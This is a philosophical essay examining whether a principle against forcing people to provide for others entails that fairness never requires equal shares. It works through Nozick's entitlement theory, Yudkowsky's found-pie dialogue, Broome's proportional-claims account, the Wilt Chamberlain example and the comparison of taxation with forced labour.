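# Does a Principle Against Forcing People to Provide for Others Imply That Fairness Never Requires Equal Shares?

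## The principle, the conclusion and the premises between them

Distributive justice is the part of political philosophy concerned with how a society should share the benefits and burdens of its economic life. Egalitarians hold that people should have equal amounts of something, such as income or opportunity. Libertarians hold that what people may keep depends on how they got it, and that nobody may use force to make one person serve another's good. Much of the modern argument between them goes back to Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and the replies of G. A. Cohen. Nozick's book made academic philosophers take libertarian ideas seriously, and it shook the convictions of Cohen, who was a socialist.

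One idea in that argument, that no one may be forced to provide for another person's needs, has supporters well beyond libertarianism. Some people infer from it that fairness can never require equal shares. They reason that equal shares have to come from somewhere, and that if they come from people who have more, someone is making those people provide for the rest. This inference depends on two unstated assumptions.

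### What the principle forbids

The full non-coercion principle is that no one may be forced to supply goods or services to meet another person's needs, unless they agreed to do so or owe compensation for a wrong they did. For example, a court may make a borrower repay a loan or make a vandal pay for a broken window. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism* attributes to Nozick a principle with the same two exceptions.

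Cohen, an opponent of the principle, gave the most careful account of the thought behind it in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986). He traced Nozick's theory to the idea of self-ownership, which is that each person has the same rights over their own body and powers as an owner has over a thing, and so owes no one any service they have not agreed to give. Cohen compares a self-owner's rights over herself to a slaveholder's rights over a slave under slave law. The slaveholder may not direct the slave to injure people, but owes none of the slave's labour to anyone else. Similarly, other people may stop a self-owner's arm from hitting them, but they may not make it serve them without her consent, even where her refusal is morally wrong.

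Nozick rules out what Cohen calls "constrained helping". He does not discourage people from helping one another, or hold that those who never help are free of blame. A man who walks past a drowning child may deserve his neighbours' contempt. The principle denies only that anyone may force him to attempt a rescue. Cohen thought this point undermined a fair amount of the indignant criticism of Nozick, who had stressed in his preface that people may still help others voluntarily.

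The principle also concerns permission to use force, even if no one ever uses it. Cohen imagines a society whose talented members willingly do the extra work that equality requires. He still counts its constitution as a breach of self-ownership, because officials would force the talented to work if they refused. If that threat were removed but the moral duty remained, Cohen's complaint would no longer apply.

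Cohen used an imagined lottery for eyes to win egalitarians' sympathy for self-ownership, though he didn't claim it was a proof. Suppose surgeons could transplant eyes easily, and the state drafted people with two good eyes into a lottery whose losers each had to give one to a blind person. Nobody deserves good eyes, and a sighted person needs a second eye less than a blind person needs a first. Even so, Cohen found that left-wing readers who had dismissed self-ownership became less confident when they considered this example. One can reject the lottery on narrower grounds than self-ownership, for instance by holding that duties to others begin only once one's own basic needs are met, and that two eyes are a basic need.

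Self-ownership and the non-coercion principle are different claims. Full self-ownership prohibits some acts that the principle does not, such as gently pushing an innocent bystander to the ground to save ten lives, which doesn't make the bystander do anything for anyone. But a person's rights over her body do not by themselves settle which goods are hers, and the principle depends on this. It prohibits forcing people to supply goods, and a person can supply only what is already hers, so a thief who hands back a bicycle has not provided its owner with one. Cohen makes a related point. That this is my arm is at least a plausible reason for thinking that I alone may decide its use, but no one has a comparable tie to any particular stretch of land. A reader can also hold the principle without basing it on self-ownership. Nozick mentions self-ownership only once in the book, as the Stanford Encyclopedia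 of Philosophy's current entry on libertarianism observes, and most of his arguments against redistribution do not rely on it.

Nozick left open whether rights may be overridden to avert "catastrophic moral horror". The conclusion that fairness never requires equal shares follows only if the principle has no such exception, because fairness might require equal rations in a catastrophe.

### What the conclusion claims

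The no-equality conclusion is the claim that fairness never requires an equal distribution of resources. This claim is very strong, and someone who thinks that modern states tax too much, or that fairness seldom requires equality, could still reject it. Nozick's stated position is weaker. On his theory of holdings, whether a distribution is just depends on how it arose, with no presumption in favour of equality. He allows that people may give away their own holdings to bring about an equal pattern, and that past injustices might be grave enough to justify a more extensive state for a time.

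In his discussion of equality of opportunity, he comes even closer to separating the two questions that the inference conflates. He first asks whether it wouldn't be fairer if a magic wand could raise a disadvantaged person's opportunities without infringing anyone's rights. He then asks separately whether such fairness could justify overriding people's entitlements to get the resources. He firmly answers no to the second question, but he never denies that the equal outcome would be fairer.

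Theorists usually measure equality by the value of people's bundles of goods, most often in money, because if everyone had the same bundle, people who like apples and people who like oranges would all gain by swapping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* distinguishes a "starting-gate" principle, which equalises wealth once and then lets people do as they like, from a stricter one that equalises income in every period. Other egalitarians care about equal welfare, meaning how well people's lives go, or equal opportunities. Equal welfare may require unequal goods, since a person with a costly disability may need more than others to live equally well. "An equal distribution of resources" therefore has to include a division of resources that makes people equal in welfare or opportunity. Otherwise someone could defend the no-equality conclusion merely by pointing out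 that people sometimes need different amounts of goods to live equally well.

The verb "requires" needs as much care as the noun, because "fairness requires equal shares" can mean three things:

- Fairness gives people a reason to bring about equal shares, which other reasons may outweigh.
- Fairness gives someone a duty to bring about equal shares, so that failing to do it is wrong.
- Fairness gives someone a duty to bring about equal shares that others may use force to make them perform.

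The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* distinguishes a reason from a duty by noting that one can value equality either as an ideal that people may decline to pursue or as something they owe one another. Peter Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, uses an example to distinguish a duty from an enforceable duty. If I owe it to my mother to attend her birthday party, I wrong her by staying away, but neither she nor anyone else may force me to go.

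### The argument that would be valid

One claim entails another if there is no consistent case in which the first is true and the second false. A single such case, called a counterexample, is enough to defeat an entailment, and it need not be common, likely or real. For example, the claim that no one may be forced to apologise does not entail that no one ever owes an apology, because we can describe without contradiction a man who owes his sister an apology that nobody may force him to make.

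As it stands, the inference from the non-coercion principle to the no-equality conclusion has the same form. The principle is about force, the conclusion is about fairness, and nothing in the principle connects the two. Two further premises would connect them. The enforceability premise is that whatever fairness requires may be enforced. The provision premise is that enforcing an equal distribution always forces someone to provide for someone else. With both premises added, the argument runs as follows.

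1. Suppose that in some case fairness requires an equal distribution.
2. By the enforceability premise, someone may enforce the equal distribution in that case.
3. By the provision premise, enforcing it forces one person to provide for another. So someone may force one person to provide for another.
4. The non-coercion principle forbids that.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false. The argument did not depend on which case it was, so there is no such case, and fairness never requires an equal distribution.

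Taken literally, the claim that fairness never requires equal shares is false. Suppose two business partners sign a contract to split their profits equally, and one of them then keeps everything. Fairness requires an equal split, and a court may enforce it without violating the principle, because the partner agreed to it. Anyone who defends the conclusion presumably means fairness apart from contracts and the repair of wrongs. The provision premise should therefore state that enforcement forces people to provide for others when they have neither agreed to do so nor done wrong, and an interesting counterexample must involve no prior contract or offence.

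With these repairs, the argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the principle and both premises must accept the conclusion. It needs both premises. Without the enforceability premise, fairness could give people a duty to share equally that no one may force them to perform, and the principle would not rule out such a duty. Without the provision premise, there could be an equal division that officials may enforce without making anyone work for, or give up property to, anyone else.

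Whether the enforceability premise is plausible depends on what "requires" means. If it means only that fairness gives us a reason, the premise is very implausible, since hardly anyone thinks that every consideration of fairness justifies force. If it means that fairness imposes an enforceable duty, the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion is then only that fairness never gives anyone an *enforceable* duty of equality. People may still have an unenforceable duty of equality, as in the birthday-party case. A defender who proves this weaker conclusion and then claims that unequal shares are never unfair has changed the meaning of "requires" partway through the argument.

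On the middle reading, where fairness imposes a duty, the premise is substantive and needs an argument. Nozick can't be cited in support, because he argues at length against the principle that all obligations are enforceable. In one of his cases, a cautious person first gets you to promise not to force her to do a certain thing, and only then promises you that she will do it. She now owes it to you, but it is implausible that her promise gave you the right to force her. He concludes that an argument for an enforceable obligation has two stages, one to show that the obligation exists and another to show that people may enforce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* treats enforceability as a usual mark of justice, though not as part of its definition (some philosophers do confine the word to enforceable duties). Its counterexample is a parent who ought to treat children fairly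 when giving them presents, though neither the children nor anyone else may rightfully compel the parent to do so. *Social Justice, Academic Philosophy*, a post on a libertarian philosophy blog, makes a similar point about governments, that justice might require something a government has no legitimate power to impose. None of this proves the enforceability premise false of equal shares, but a defender has to explain why fairness in distribution, in particular, should come with a right to use force.

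The provision premise has better precedent in the literature. Nozick argues that when a state enforces an equal pattern, it gives each citizen a claim on what other people do and make. Cohen reports that Nozick counts redistributive taxation as constrained helping, but adds "or so Nozick thinks". As this aside suggests, one can accept the ban on constrained helping and still dispute what it covers. The word "always" makes the premise vulnerable, because the premise has to hold for goods that nobody made as well as for wages, and for land that nobody yet owns as well as for a farm that someone has worked for thirty years.

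### Refuting equality, supporting it, or neither

The principle could bear on equality in three ways. It could refute equality by entailing the no-equality conclusion. It could support equality, if someone who takes it seriously and adds a plausible view of who owns the natural world ends up with equal shares. Or it could be compatible with both equal and unequal shares. Showing that the principle does not refute equality does not show that it supports equality.

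In 1986, Cohen argued that affirming self-ownership does not justify the unequal holdings of natural resources that Nozick combines with it. He also tentatively concluded that no constitution that respects self-ownership can guarantee equality of condition, meaning equality in how people's lives go or in the means they end up with. The two claims are compatible, and the second is very different from the claim that fairness never requires equal shares, because it concerns only what a whole society can guarantee, using force if necessary.

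Since the question is whether the principle entails the conclusion, a case can refute the inference even for a reader who has no sympathy for equality. Many people reject strict equality because everyone could be better off if incomes differed, or because some people deserve more than others. Such a reader may respond to a proposed counterexample by saying that fairness does not require equal shares there. That may be right, but it matters only if the non-coercion principle makes it right. A reader who has to appeal to waste or desert to reject the equal division is relying on a premise other than the principle. For the same reason, "consistent" has to mean free of contradiction. Insisting that egalitarian views are false in every possible world would not defend the inference, because by that standard any claim at all would entail the no-equality conclusion.

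Five of the six cases test the provision premise: a pie that three strangers find, a star player's taxed earnings, two islands whose inhabitants hold the land on different terms, and a starving person who takes from another's surplus. These cases differ in who made the goods, who owns the natural world, and who uses force on whom. The sixth case, a doctor who chooses to work for equal pay, tests the enforceability premise because nobody forces anyone.

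## A pie found in a forest by three strangers

An equal division is most likely to take nothing from anyone when nobody made the thing being divided. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), an American writer on rationality, describes such a case in *The Bedrock of Fairness*, a short dialogue from a series of blog posts about what moral words mean. Three people called Xannon, Yancy and Zaire are walking separately through a forest when they reach a clearing at the same moment and find a blueberry pie. All three agree to divide it fairly, but they disagree about what that means.

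Yancy wants each of them to get a third of the pie. Zaire wants half for himself and a quarter for each of the others, because he is hungry. Xannon agrees with Yancy about the pie but also wants to settle the disagreement fairly, by averaging the three proposals. Two of the proposals are for equal thirds, so Zaire would get (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 14/36 of the pie, and the others would get (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) ÷ 3 = 11/36 each.

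Neither of the others accepts this. Zaire doesn't see why an opinion should count double because two people hold it. Yancy complains that an equal split already took Zaire's wishes into account, so averaging counts them again and rewards him for being selfish. Peiter, one of Yudkowsky's commenters, noticed that Zaire could easily exploit the method. If he had asked for the whole pie, the average would have given him 20/36. The others could protect themselves by demanding as much for themselves as he does, which would bring the average back to a third each.

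### Whether thirds is only Yancy's preference

Yancy wants to split the pie equally, and Zaire wants half. Zaire argues that "fair" adds nothing to "equal", and that calling either division fair is just a way of trying to get more pie. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy, partly because he thinks fairness can't consist in agreement. Yancy imagines that all three grew up in a society where everyone believed men should get twice as much pie as women. That division would be unfair even though nobody would dispute it.

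Defining "fair" as whatever everyone thinks is fair would also be circular. In a later post, *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), Yudkowsky compares it to defining "fzeem" as whatever everyone thinks is fzeem. People need some content in mind before they have anything to agree about. He thinks the content of fairness has something to do with equal division, and that starting from it is no more high-handed than starting from the axioms of arithmetic in mathematics.

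The comparison with arithmetic won't persuade someone who doubts that people share one concept of fairness as they share the counting numbers. A simpler argument that equal thirds is more than Yancy's preference is that his proposal stays the same if the travellers swap names, whereas Zaire's gives the half to someone else. A commenter called drnickbone made this argument about Yudkowsky's dialogue. Zaire can still defend his half without favouring himself, but only by citing something about his situation, such as hunger, that would count equally if it were true of Yancy.

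Once reasons of that kind come in, "fair" seems to mean something more complicated than equal division. In a forum exchange on the later post, *The pie example appears to treat "fair" as a 1-place word*, one reader describes Yancy as splitting windfalls equally by weight and Zaire as splitting them equally by desire. The reader accepts that we can define either concept precisely, but doubts that one of them is objectively what "fair" means. Yudkowsky allows in *By Which It May Be Judged* that fairness can get much more complicated, but says that thirds is the answer here because the set-up has removed or equalised everything else fairness might depend on, such as who did the work.

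A counterexample only has to show that fairness requires equal shares of this pie, which is a more modest claim than that fairness is equality. The ambiguity of "fair" doesn't much help someone who thinks fairness never requires equal shares. If they defined fairness to cover only what people have made, bought or promised, it would never require dividing a found pie into thirds, but that would follow from the definition and not from the principle against forcing people to provide for others.

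### Claims in proportion to their strength

The philosopher John Broome's account of fairness explains why equal shares are right in some cases and unequal shares in others. As Wintein and Heilmann (2024) state it in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, fairness requires a distributor to satisfy people's claims in proportion to their strength. A claim is a special kind of reason for giving someone a good, namely a duty owed to that person. Xannon would enjoy the pie most, which may be a reason to give it to Xannon, but it doesn't follow that anyone owes it to Xannon.

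Claims have an amount as well as a strength, and Wintein and Heilmann use two examples to distinguish the two. Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. Both debts bind him equally, so the claims have the same strength but different amounts. Paying half of each debt gives Abram 10 and Benvolio 30. In the second example, Anna and Beta have built a project worth 20. Anna worked on it one day a week and Beta three. Each has a claim on the same 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so Anna should get 5 and Beta 15.

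The pie case works like the project case. Each traveller has a claim to the whole pie, so the claims are equal in amount and only their strengths matter. Each traveller's share is the strength of their claim divided by the total strength of all three claims.

- With three equal claims, each traveller gets 1 ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), which is a third.
- If Zaire's claim is twice as strong as each of the others, he gets 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 1), which is half, and Xannon and Yancy get a quarter each.

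The second division is the one Zaire asked for. So on Broome's account, Yancy and Zaire may agree about what fairness is and disagree only about whether being hungry makes a person's claim twice as strong.

Broome's formula only compares people with one another, so it has the odd consequence that three travellers who leave the pie to rot have treated each other perfectly fairly. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly* (2017), quotes Broome as holding that equal claimants are treated perfectly fairly if they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Wintein and Heilmann think fairness also has an absolute side. They think Anna and Beta together have a claim to all 20 because they produced it together, so giving them less would be unfair. It is less clear that three strangers have a joint claim to the whole of a pie they merely found. But fairness requires equal shares of the pie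 whether it requires a third each or only the same amount each.

George Weinberg, another of Yudkowsky's commenters, raises a more serious difficulty. He thinks none of the three has a good argument for being entitled to any of the pie, so it is hard to see why the first to grab it would do wrong. If he is right, all three claims have zero strength, and Broome's formula gives no answer because it divides zero by zero. An egalitarian has to concede that an equal lack of claims is not enough to support thirds, and that each traveller needs some claim, perhaps because each can object to being shut out of something that was open to all of them. Still, a person can accept the non-coercion principle without contradiction whether or not they share Weinberg's view that nobody has a claim on an unowned thing until someone takes it.

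### Stopping someone and making someone provide

Suppose Zaire reaches for half the pie and Yancy holds his arm until he settles for a third. Yancy has used force, but Zaire has not supplied any goods, because the pie wasn't his, or performed a service, because he only left some of it alone. So if the three have equal claims, Yancy may enforce equal shares without making anyone provide for anyone else, and the provision premise fails here.

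A defender of the premise might argue that Yancy did force Zaire to provide for Xannon and Yancy, because Zaire left more for them by leaving two thirds of the pie alone. But by that reasoning, every property right forces people to provide for others. A law against trespass, for example, would force hikers to provide for farmers, because keeping hikers off a field leaves more of it for the farmer. Anyone who counts restraint as provision therefore has to give up either the principle or private property, and most people who hold the principle want to keep both.

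A better reply is that the pie becomes Zaire's as soon as he picks it up, so taking two thirds of it would force him to supply goods. But this reply needs a rule that whoever first seizes an unowned thing owns all of it, however little that leaves for others. That rule may be correct, but it is a further premise about ownership, which the principle doesn't settle for either land or pies.

Some versions of the case do involve forced service. If the pie were stuck in a tree that only Zaire could climb, the others would breach the principle by making him climb it, even if he kept a third. In the clearing, everyone can reach the pie and take a share. Nobody has to force Yancy to guard it either, since permission to enforce a division doesn't oblige anyone to enforce it. If Zaire eats half the pie before the others can stop him, they may demand that he make it up to them later, because the principle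 makes an exception for people who owe compensation for a wrong. But he wronged them only if they already had a claim to equal shares, so the exception can't establish that claim.

### The baker, the searcher and the hungry traveller

Constant, a persistent critic in the discussion of Yudkowsky's dialogue, argued that an edible pie must be recent, so its baker is probably nearby and has a much better claim to it than the three travellers, who should leave it alone. This seems right about real pies. Sebastian Hagen suggested adding a note in which the baker gives the pie to whoever finds it. In the 2012 version, *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky removes the baker altogether. That pie comes from outside the story and sits in unclaimed territory, and all three people first see it at exactly the same moment.

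Removing the baker makes a cleaner test than adding the note, because a giver can decide who gets the gift. Another commenter imagined that Zaire's wife had baked the pie and left it in the forest for him, with a label under the plate to prove it. The pie would then be his, and the principle would forbid making him hand over two thirds of it.

The travellers might also differ in how they came to find the pie. Suppose Zaire had been searching the ground for food while Xannon and Yancy watched birds. The economist Israel Kirzner defended a finders-keepers rule in *Discovery, Capitalism, and Distributive Justice* (1989). He argued that a resource nobody has noticed might as well not exist, so the person who discovers it has in a sense created it and may keep it. On this view the pie is Zaire's. One can doubt that noticing a thing amounts to creating it, especially if someone else would have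 noticed it a minute later. But even if Kirzner is right, his rule gives Zaire no advantage in the original case, where nobody was searching and all three found the pie together, because they would all have the same claim to it as discoverers.

Constant pointed out that exact ties are rare. JamesAndrix answered that people who arrive at nearly the same time usually treat it as a tie and share, which is easier and perhaps safer than arguing about who was first. Constant replied that a common practice isn't necessarily a fair one. For example, when two cars reach a junction together, the one on the right goes first, though nobody thinks its driver deserves to.

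Yudkowsky meant Zaire as an example of simple greed, but several readers took Zaire's argument from hunger seriously. One of them, taryneast, observed that it would be absurd to give everyone on Earth an equal portion of insulin when only diabetics need it. Another reader answered that diabetics pay for their insulin. That answer depends on people having produced the insulin and having a say in what happens to it, which isn't true of the pie. Need may well strengthen a person's claim to something nobody made. If it makes Zaire's claim twice as strong, he should get half, and the pie as Yudkowsky first described it is not a case where fairness requires equal slices. But if all three are equally hungry, this objection to equal slices disappears, and the non-coercion principle doesn't supply another.

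Lewis Powell raised a harder case, in which all three travellers have swallowed poison and the only antidote is a whole blueberry pie. If they split the pie into thirds, they will all die. He also asked whether the other two should still get some of the "(delicious) antidote" if only one traveller had swallowed the poison. It seems clear that they shouldn't, and Broome can explain why, since the person who will die without the pie has by far the strongest claim.

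When all three will die without the pie, their claims to it are equal, but it is useless in pieces. Broome proposes a lottery for goods that people can't divide, with each person's chance matching the strength of their claim. Similarly, in *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky would flip a three-sided coin if three people were starving and a pie could save only one of them. The coin gives them equal chances, but one person ends up with the whole pie. The poisoned travellers therefore show that equal claims don't always call for equal shares, but they don't show that equal claims never do.

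### Goods that fall like manna

Constant's broader complaint was that the example had become too contrived. If fairness only matters when a flying monster bakes a pie and three strangers arrive at the same instant, Constant argued, it is nearly irrelevant to real life. It is reasonable to doubt how much we can learn about taxes or wages from the pie, but the inference still fails, because a counterexample need not be likely or real.

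Nozick also defends the use of small, artificial cases. He criticises John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was the leading egalitarian work of the time, for applying his principles only to the basic structure of a whole society and rejecting counterexamples drawn from small cases. Nozick thinks we often judge small situations more reliably than whole societies, and that a principle of justice which fails in ordinary small cases needs a special explanation.

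He himself imagines a "social pie" that somehow appears. No one has any claim on it, and people must agree unanimously on how to divide it. Leaving aside threats and people who hold out for more, he says that they would undoubtedly suggest an equal division and find it plausible. He then imagines goods that fall from heaven like manna, in a quantity that depends on how people agree to share them. He finds it plausible that people who couldn't make threats or hold out would agree to Rawls's difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they make the worst-off people as well off as possible.

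Nozick calls the equal division a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option people settle on because it stands out. People might settle on thirds for that reason even if fairness didn't require it. Nozick also argues against any presumption in favour of equality. If I go to one cinema rather than the one next door, I don't have to justify treating the two owners differently. He thinks the demand for justification fits best where a single person or group deals with everyone and has no right to treat them on a whim. That fits an official handing out benefits better than it fits three strangers in a clearing. So Nozick could consistently hold that Zaire does nothing unfair by taking half. But his reason would be that there is no presumption in favour of equality, and a person can reject that while agreeing with him that no one may be forced to provide for others.

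Nozick's main point about manna is that it is a bad model for most goods. He imagines students who have sat an exam but don't yet know their marks, and who have to divide the total among themselves. They would probably agree to equal marks, although their answers had earned them different ones. He thinks that most things, like those marks, come into the world with particular people already entitled to them. He allows that a complete theory of justice might also cover objects that appeared from nowhere, and suggests that the usual theories of distributive justice may be of some use there. He could hardly suggest this if he thought that dividing such objects by a pattern always took them from an owner.

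In an endnote, he proposes moving step by step from goods that appear from nowhere to the goods of our own world, and asking whether the slightest entitlement outweighs everything else. Suppose the pie has landed in mud, and Zaire picks it up and wipes the dish clean. On Broome's formula, this might make Zaire's claim a little stronger than the others', say 1.1 to 1, and he would get about 35 per cent of the pie. If the slightest entitlement outweighs everything else, he would get all of it. We can't use the non-coercion principle to decide which answer is right, because it doesn't settle how much of a thing people come to own by working on it.

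## A star player's earnings and the tax on them

Nobody in the story made the forest pie, but someone had to work for almost everything that people buy and sell. For such goods, it is much more persuasive to argue that if people may not be forced to provide for others, fairness never requires equal shares. Defenders of this argument can add that people often have more because others freely chose to pay them, and that taking someone's earnings for a day is much like making them work that day for somebody else.

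Nozick gave the best-known arguments for both claims, but he did not conclude that fairness never requires equal shares. He observes that anyone who believes in moral limits on how we may treat people must accept that they may have no permissible way to achieve some of their goals. He thinks egalitarians will often face painful conflicts of this kind.

### Ownership as a matter of history

Nozick's account of ownership, the entitlement theory, has three parts. A principle of acquisition covers how people may come to own unowned things. A principle of transfer covers how they may pass things on, for example by sale or gift but not by fraud. A principle of rectification covers what people owe when someone has broken either of the first two. He leaves the details open, apart from a condition that taking unowned things mustn't leave other people worse off. If nobody had ever broken the rules,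 people would be entitled to whatever they had justly taken from nature or received from someone entitled to it, and to nothing else.

Whether a distribution is just depends on how people got their holdings. It may be just for you to have ten and me five, but the same amounts would be unjust if you had stolen your ten. Nozick compares just transfers to valid steps in a proof. Just steps from a just starting point always lead to a just distribution, as valid steps from true premises always lead to true conclusions. He notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because a conclusion is true if it could be derived from true premises, even if nobody derives it, but a thief isn't entitled to his loot merely because his victims could have given it to him.

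Nearly all rival theories require shares to follow some pattern, such as equality or distribution by need, merit or effort. Nozick's most famous example is meant to show that people who are free to use their shares will upset any such pattern.

### Twenty-five cents from each of a million fans

Nozick asks readers to imagine that wealth is distributed in whatever way they think is just, which could be equal shares. Wilt Chamberlain, a star basketball player, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his team's home games. The fans drop the money into a separate box with his name on it, and they think the game is well worth the price. A million people come during the season, so Chamberlain ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has.

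Nozick thinks it is hard to find anything unjust in this. The reader has already granted that the fans were entitled to their money, and the fans chose to spend it on basketball rather than on sweets or magazines. People who stayed at home still have what they had before. If they had no claim on the fans' money before the season, it is unclear how they could have acquired one when the fans gave it to Chamberlain.

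Suppose Chamberlain and a million fans each started with $10,000. At the end of the season, each fan has $9,999.75 and Chamberlain has $260,000. To make their holdings equal again, officials have to take $250,000 from him and give 25 cents back to each fan. Everyone then has $10,000, but Chamberlain has played the season unpaid while the fans watched for free. If he plays next year on the same terms, the officials will have to do this again.

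Nozick concludes that no pattern can last without continual interference in people's lives. Officials must either keep stopping people from transferring their shares or keep taking back what others chose to give. He thinks letting people keep such payments for a while doesn't avoid the problem, because it is hard to see why they should keep them for a year if they may not keep them for good. Gifts upset a pattern as much as sales do. If several people each give a friend part of their equal shares, the friend has more than the pattern allows. Nozick remarks that patterned principles seem to let people spend their shares on themselves but not on one another, which makes giving within families a problem for egalitarians.

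People could also preserve the pattern voluntarily. Nozick calls this unrealistic because everyone would have to want the pattern more than anything else, know which of their actions would upset it, and coordinate with strangers across society. He is probably right about large societies, but it is logically possible for people to keep their shares equal without being forced.

The example is also an argument only against maintaining equality, not against starting with it, because Nozick lets readers start from equal shares. Someone who thinks fairness requires giving everyone $10,000 once and then leaving them alone can agree with everything Nozick says about Chamberlain. Nozick grants the starting shares only for the sake of argument, so the example doesn't support an equal start either. It leaves open whether fairness requires one, so it doesn't establish the no-equality conclusion that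 fairness never does.

An egalitarian who wants equality to last can question what the starting shares included. Nozick asks what people's shares were for, if not to do something with, but a right to use a thing needn't include a right to pass it on. A railway pass, for example, may let its holder travel every day without letting her sell it. Similarly, the reader who chose equal shares may have meant that people could spend their money, but not that the recipient could keep all of it tax-free. The drawback of this reply is that a share people can't freely give away is worth less to them. Still, Nozick gets his result partly by assuming that the starting shares came with an unlimited right of transfer.

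The non-coercion principle also doesn't rule out every way of keeping holdings equal in the Chamberlain example. Suppose officials ban the box with Chamberlain's name on it. The fans keep their quarters, and Chamberlain can play for nothing or stay at home. Most of us would think this ban a silly and oppressive restriction on liberty, but it doesn't force anyone to supply goods or services to anyone else. To condemn it, a defender of the inference needs a broader principle against interfering with peaceful exchanges. The defender has a better chance of using the non-coercion principle against the other method, in which officials let Chamberlain collect the $250,000 and then take it from him.

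Newer defences of the example concentrate on that method. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society?* (2026) rejects two reasons for taking the money: that people like Chamberlain owe society compensation, and that the distribution of advantages such as talent is morally arbitrary, an idea associated with Rawls. It concludes that redistribution still has no rationale. Even if both replies succeed, they show only that two arguments for redistribution fail. They don't address whether the fans and Chamberlain should have started out equal.

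### Ten hours a week for other people

Nozick's argument about taxation applies to ordinary workers as well as stars. He writes that "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". Suppose a woman works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour and pays a tax of 25 per cent. She earns $800 and pays $200, which is what she makes in ten hours. The government gives all of the $200 to poorer people.

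A law could instead make her spend ten hours a week working unpaid for the same people. Most of us would object to this law even if we thought the people deserved help. Nozick observes that opponents of forced labour would object even to making unemployed hippies work for the needy. But under the tax, too, she works 40 hours and keeps the pay for 30, so it is not obvious why we should object to the law and not to the tax.

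Readers disagree about how literally to take "on a par". A guide to Nozick's work by Essential Scholars (2023) interprets him as claiming that taxation is morally equivalent to forced labour, though not literally forced labour. Jason Brennan, a philosopher sympathetic to the argument, interprets it as claiming that at least some taxation amounts to requiring people to work. Nozick admitted in a footnote that he was unsure whether his arguments show that such taxation is one kind of forced labour, or only that the two are so similar that it is illuminating to think of one in light of the other. If they are merely similar, an opponent can accept the similarity and argue that the differences matter.

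The most obvious difference is that the woman may choose to work less. If she works 20 hours, she pays $100, and if she doesn't work at all, she pays nothing. Nozick anticipates this reply. He asks us to imagine a series of systems of forced labour, in which the first assigns everyone a job, the next offers a choice of two jobs, and so on. He is right that a wider choice of compulsory jobs doesn't make the work voluntary. But the tax also lets her choose to do no taxable work, and someone who can choose not to work isn't being forced to work.

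Nozick also argues that the tax limits the woman's alternatives by a threat of force. She can pay the tax or get by on a bare subsistence income, a choice that other people deliberately imposed on her. The Mises Institute's *Taxation and Forced Labor* describes a newer defence of the argument by the philosopher Adam Moore, who similarly asks what right the government has to put people in a position where they must earn less to avoid the tax.

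Whether the government may take the money is a fair question, but it is separate from whether the government forces anyone to work. A gang that takes a quarter of whatever travellers are carrying on a certain road is robbing them, even though they could have stayed at home, but it isn't forcing anyone to travel. A tax on wages could be unjust in the same way without being forced labour.

Taylor (2005), in *Self-Ownership and the Limits of Libertarianism*, makes the distinction exact by comparing two kinds of tax. A lump-sum tax is a fixed amount that people owe whatever they do. Let w be a person's hourly wage, L the hours she works, M her income from other sources such as rent, and T the lump-sum tax. What she spends can't exceed what she receives:

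spending + T ≤ wL + M

Even if she buys nothing, she can't pay a tax T greater than her total income, wL + M. So if the tax is greater than her other income, M, she has to work at least (T − M) ÷ w hours. If she owes $200 a week, receives $50 in rent and can earn $20 an hour, she must work at least (200 − 50) ÷ 20 = 7.5 hours a week. She can't choose to be idle, because the government will punish her if she doesn't pay.

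A 25 per cent tax on wages takes 0.25wL, which is zero if she doesn't work. Taylor concludes that a lump-sum tax can compel people to work and that a proportional tax doesn't. He compares the lump-sum tax to an arrangement in some Southern US cities before the Civil War, where slaveholders let enslaved people find their own jobs and keep part of their wages, as long as they brought back a fixed sum every week or month.

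Nozick has another argument, which doesn't depend on what counts as force. One man likes watching sunsets, which are free, and another likes films and has to earn the price of a ticket. Nozick asks why the state may seize some of the second man's earnings to help the needy if it may not seize the first man's leisure. Taylor discusses another pair, from the philosopher Richard Arneson. Two people have the same abilities, but one surfs, begs for food and sleeps on the beach, while the other works 100 hours a week to fill a garage with BMWs. A tax on wages takes nothing from the surfer and a great deal from the worker, although the surfer could have earned just as much.

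This is a good argument that taxes on wages treat people unequally because of their tastes. But we could remove the inequality by taxing neither the wage earner nor the surfer, or by taxing both on what they could earn. The second option is a lump-sum tax that might force the surfer to work, and Arneson accepts that forced labour is sometimes permissible. Nozick acknowledges that his questions won't trouble people who accept forced labour for the needy. They should trouble people who think taxing wages is fine but forcing surfers to work is outrageous.

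That workers are free to work less is therefore a good reply to the claim that taxation is literally forced labour. But it doesn't show that the tax is compatible with the non-coercion principle, because the principle forbids forcing people to supply goods as well as services. If the $200 belongs to the woman, the government forces her to supply it even if nobody forced her to earn it. Defending the provision premise here requires only the claim that her wages belong to her before tax.

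Some taxes might satisfy even that version of the principle. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues in *Taxation with Representation* (2005) that minimal taxation is justified because people get more in benefits than they pay, and that Nozick's comparison overlooks this. If the woman's taxes pay for police who protect her, she isn't simply providing for somebody else. But this defence doesn't easily extend to a tax that equalises wealth, because such a tax takes more money from some people than it gives back to them.

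Edward Feser notes in *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* that Nozick allows taxes to fund a minimal state, which protects people from force, theft and fraud, but rejects taxes on earnings for anything further, such as welfare, the arts or scientific research. Feser suspects that applying Nozick's arguments consistently would rule out the minimal state's taxes too. That seems plausible if some citizens must pay to protect others who can't pay for themselves.

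### Whether the wages are hers before tax

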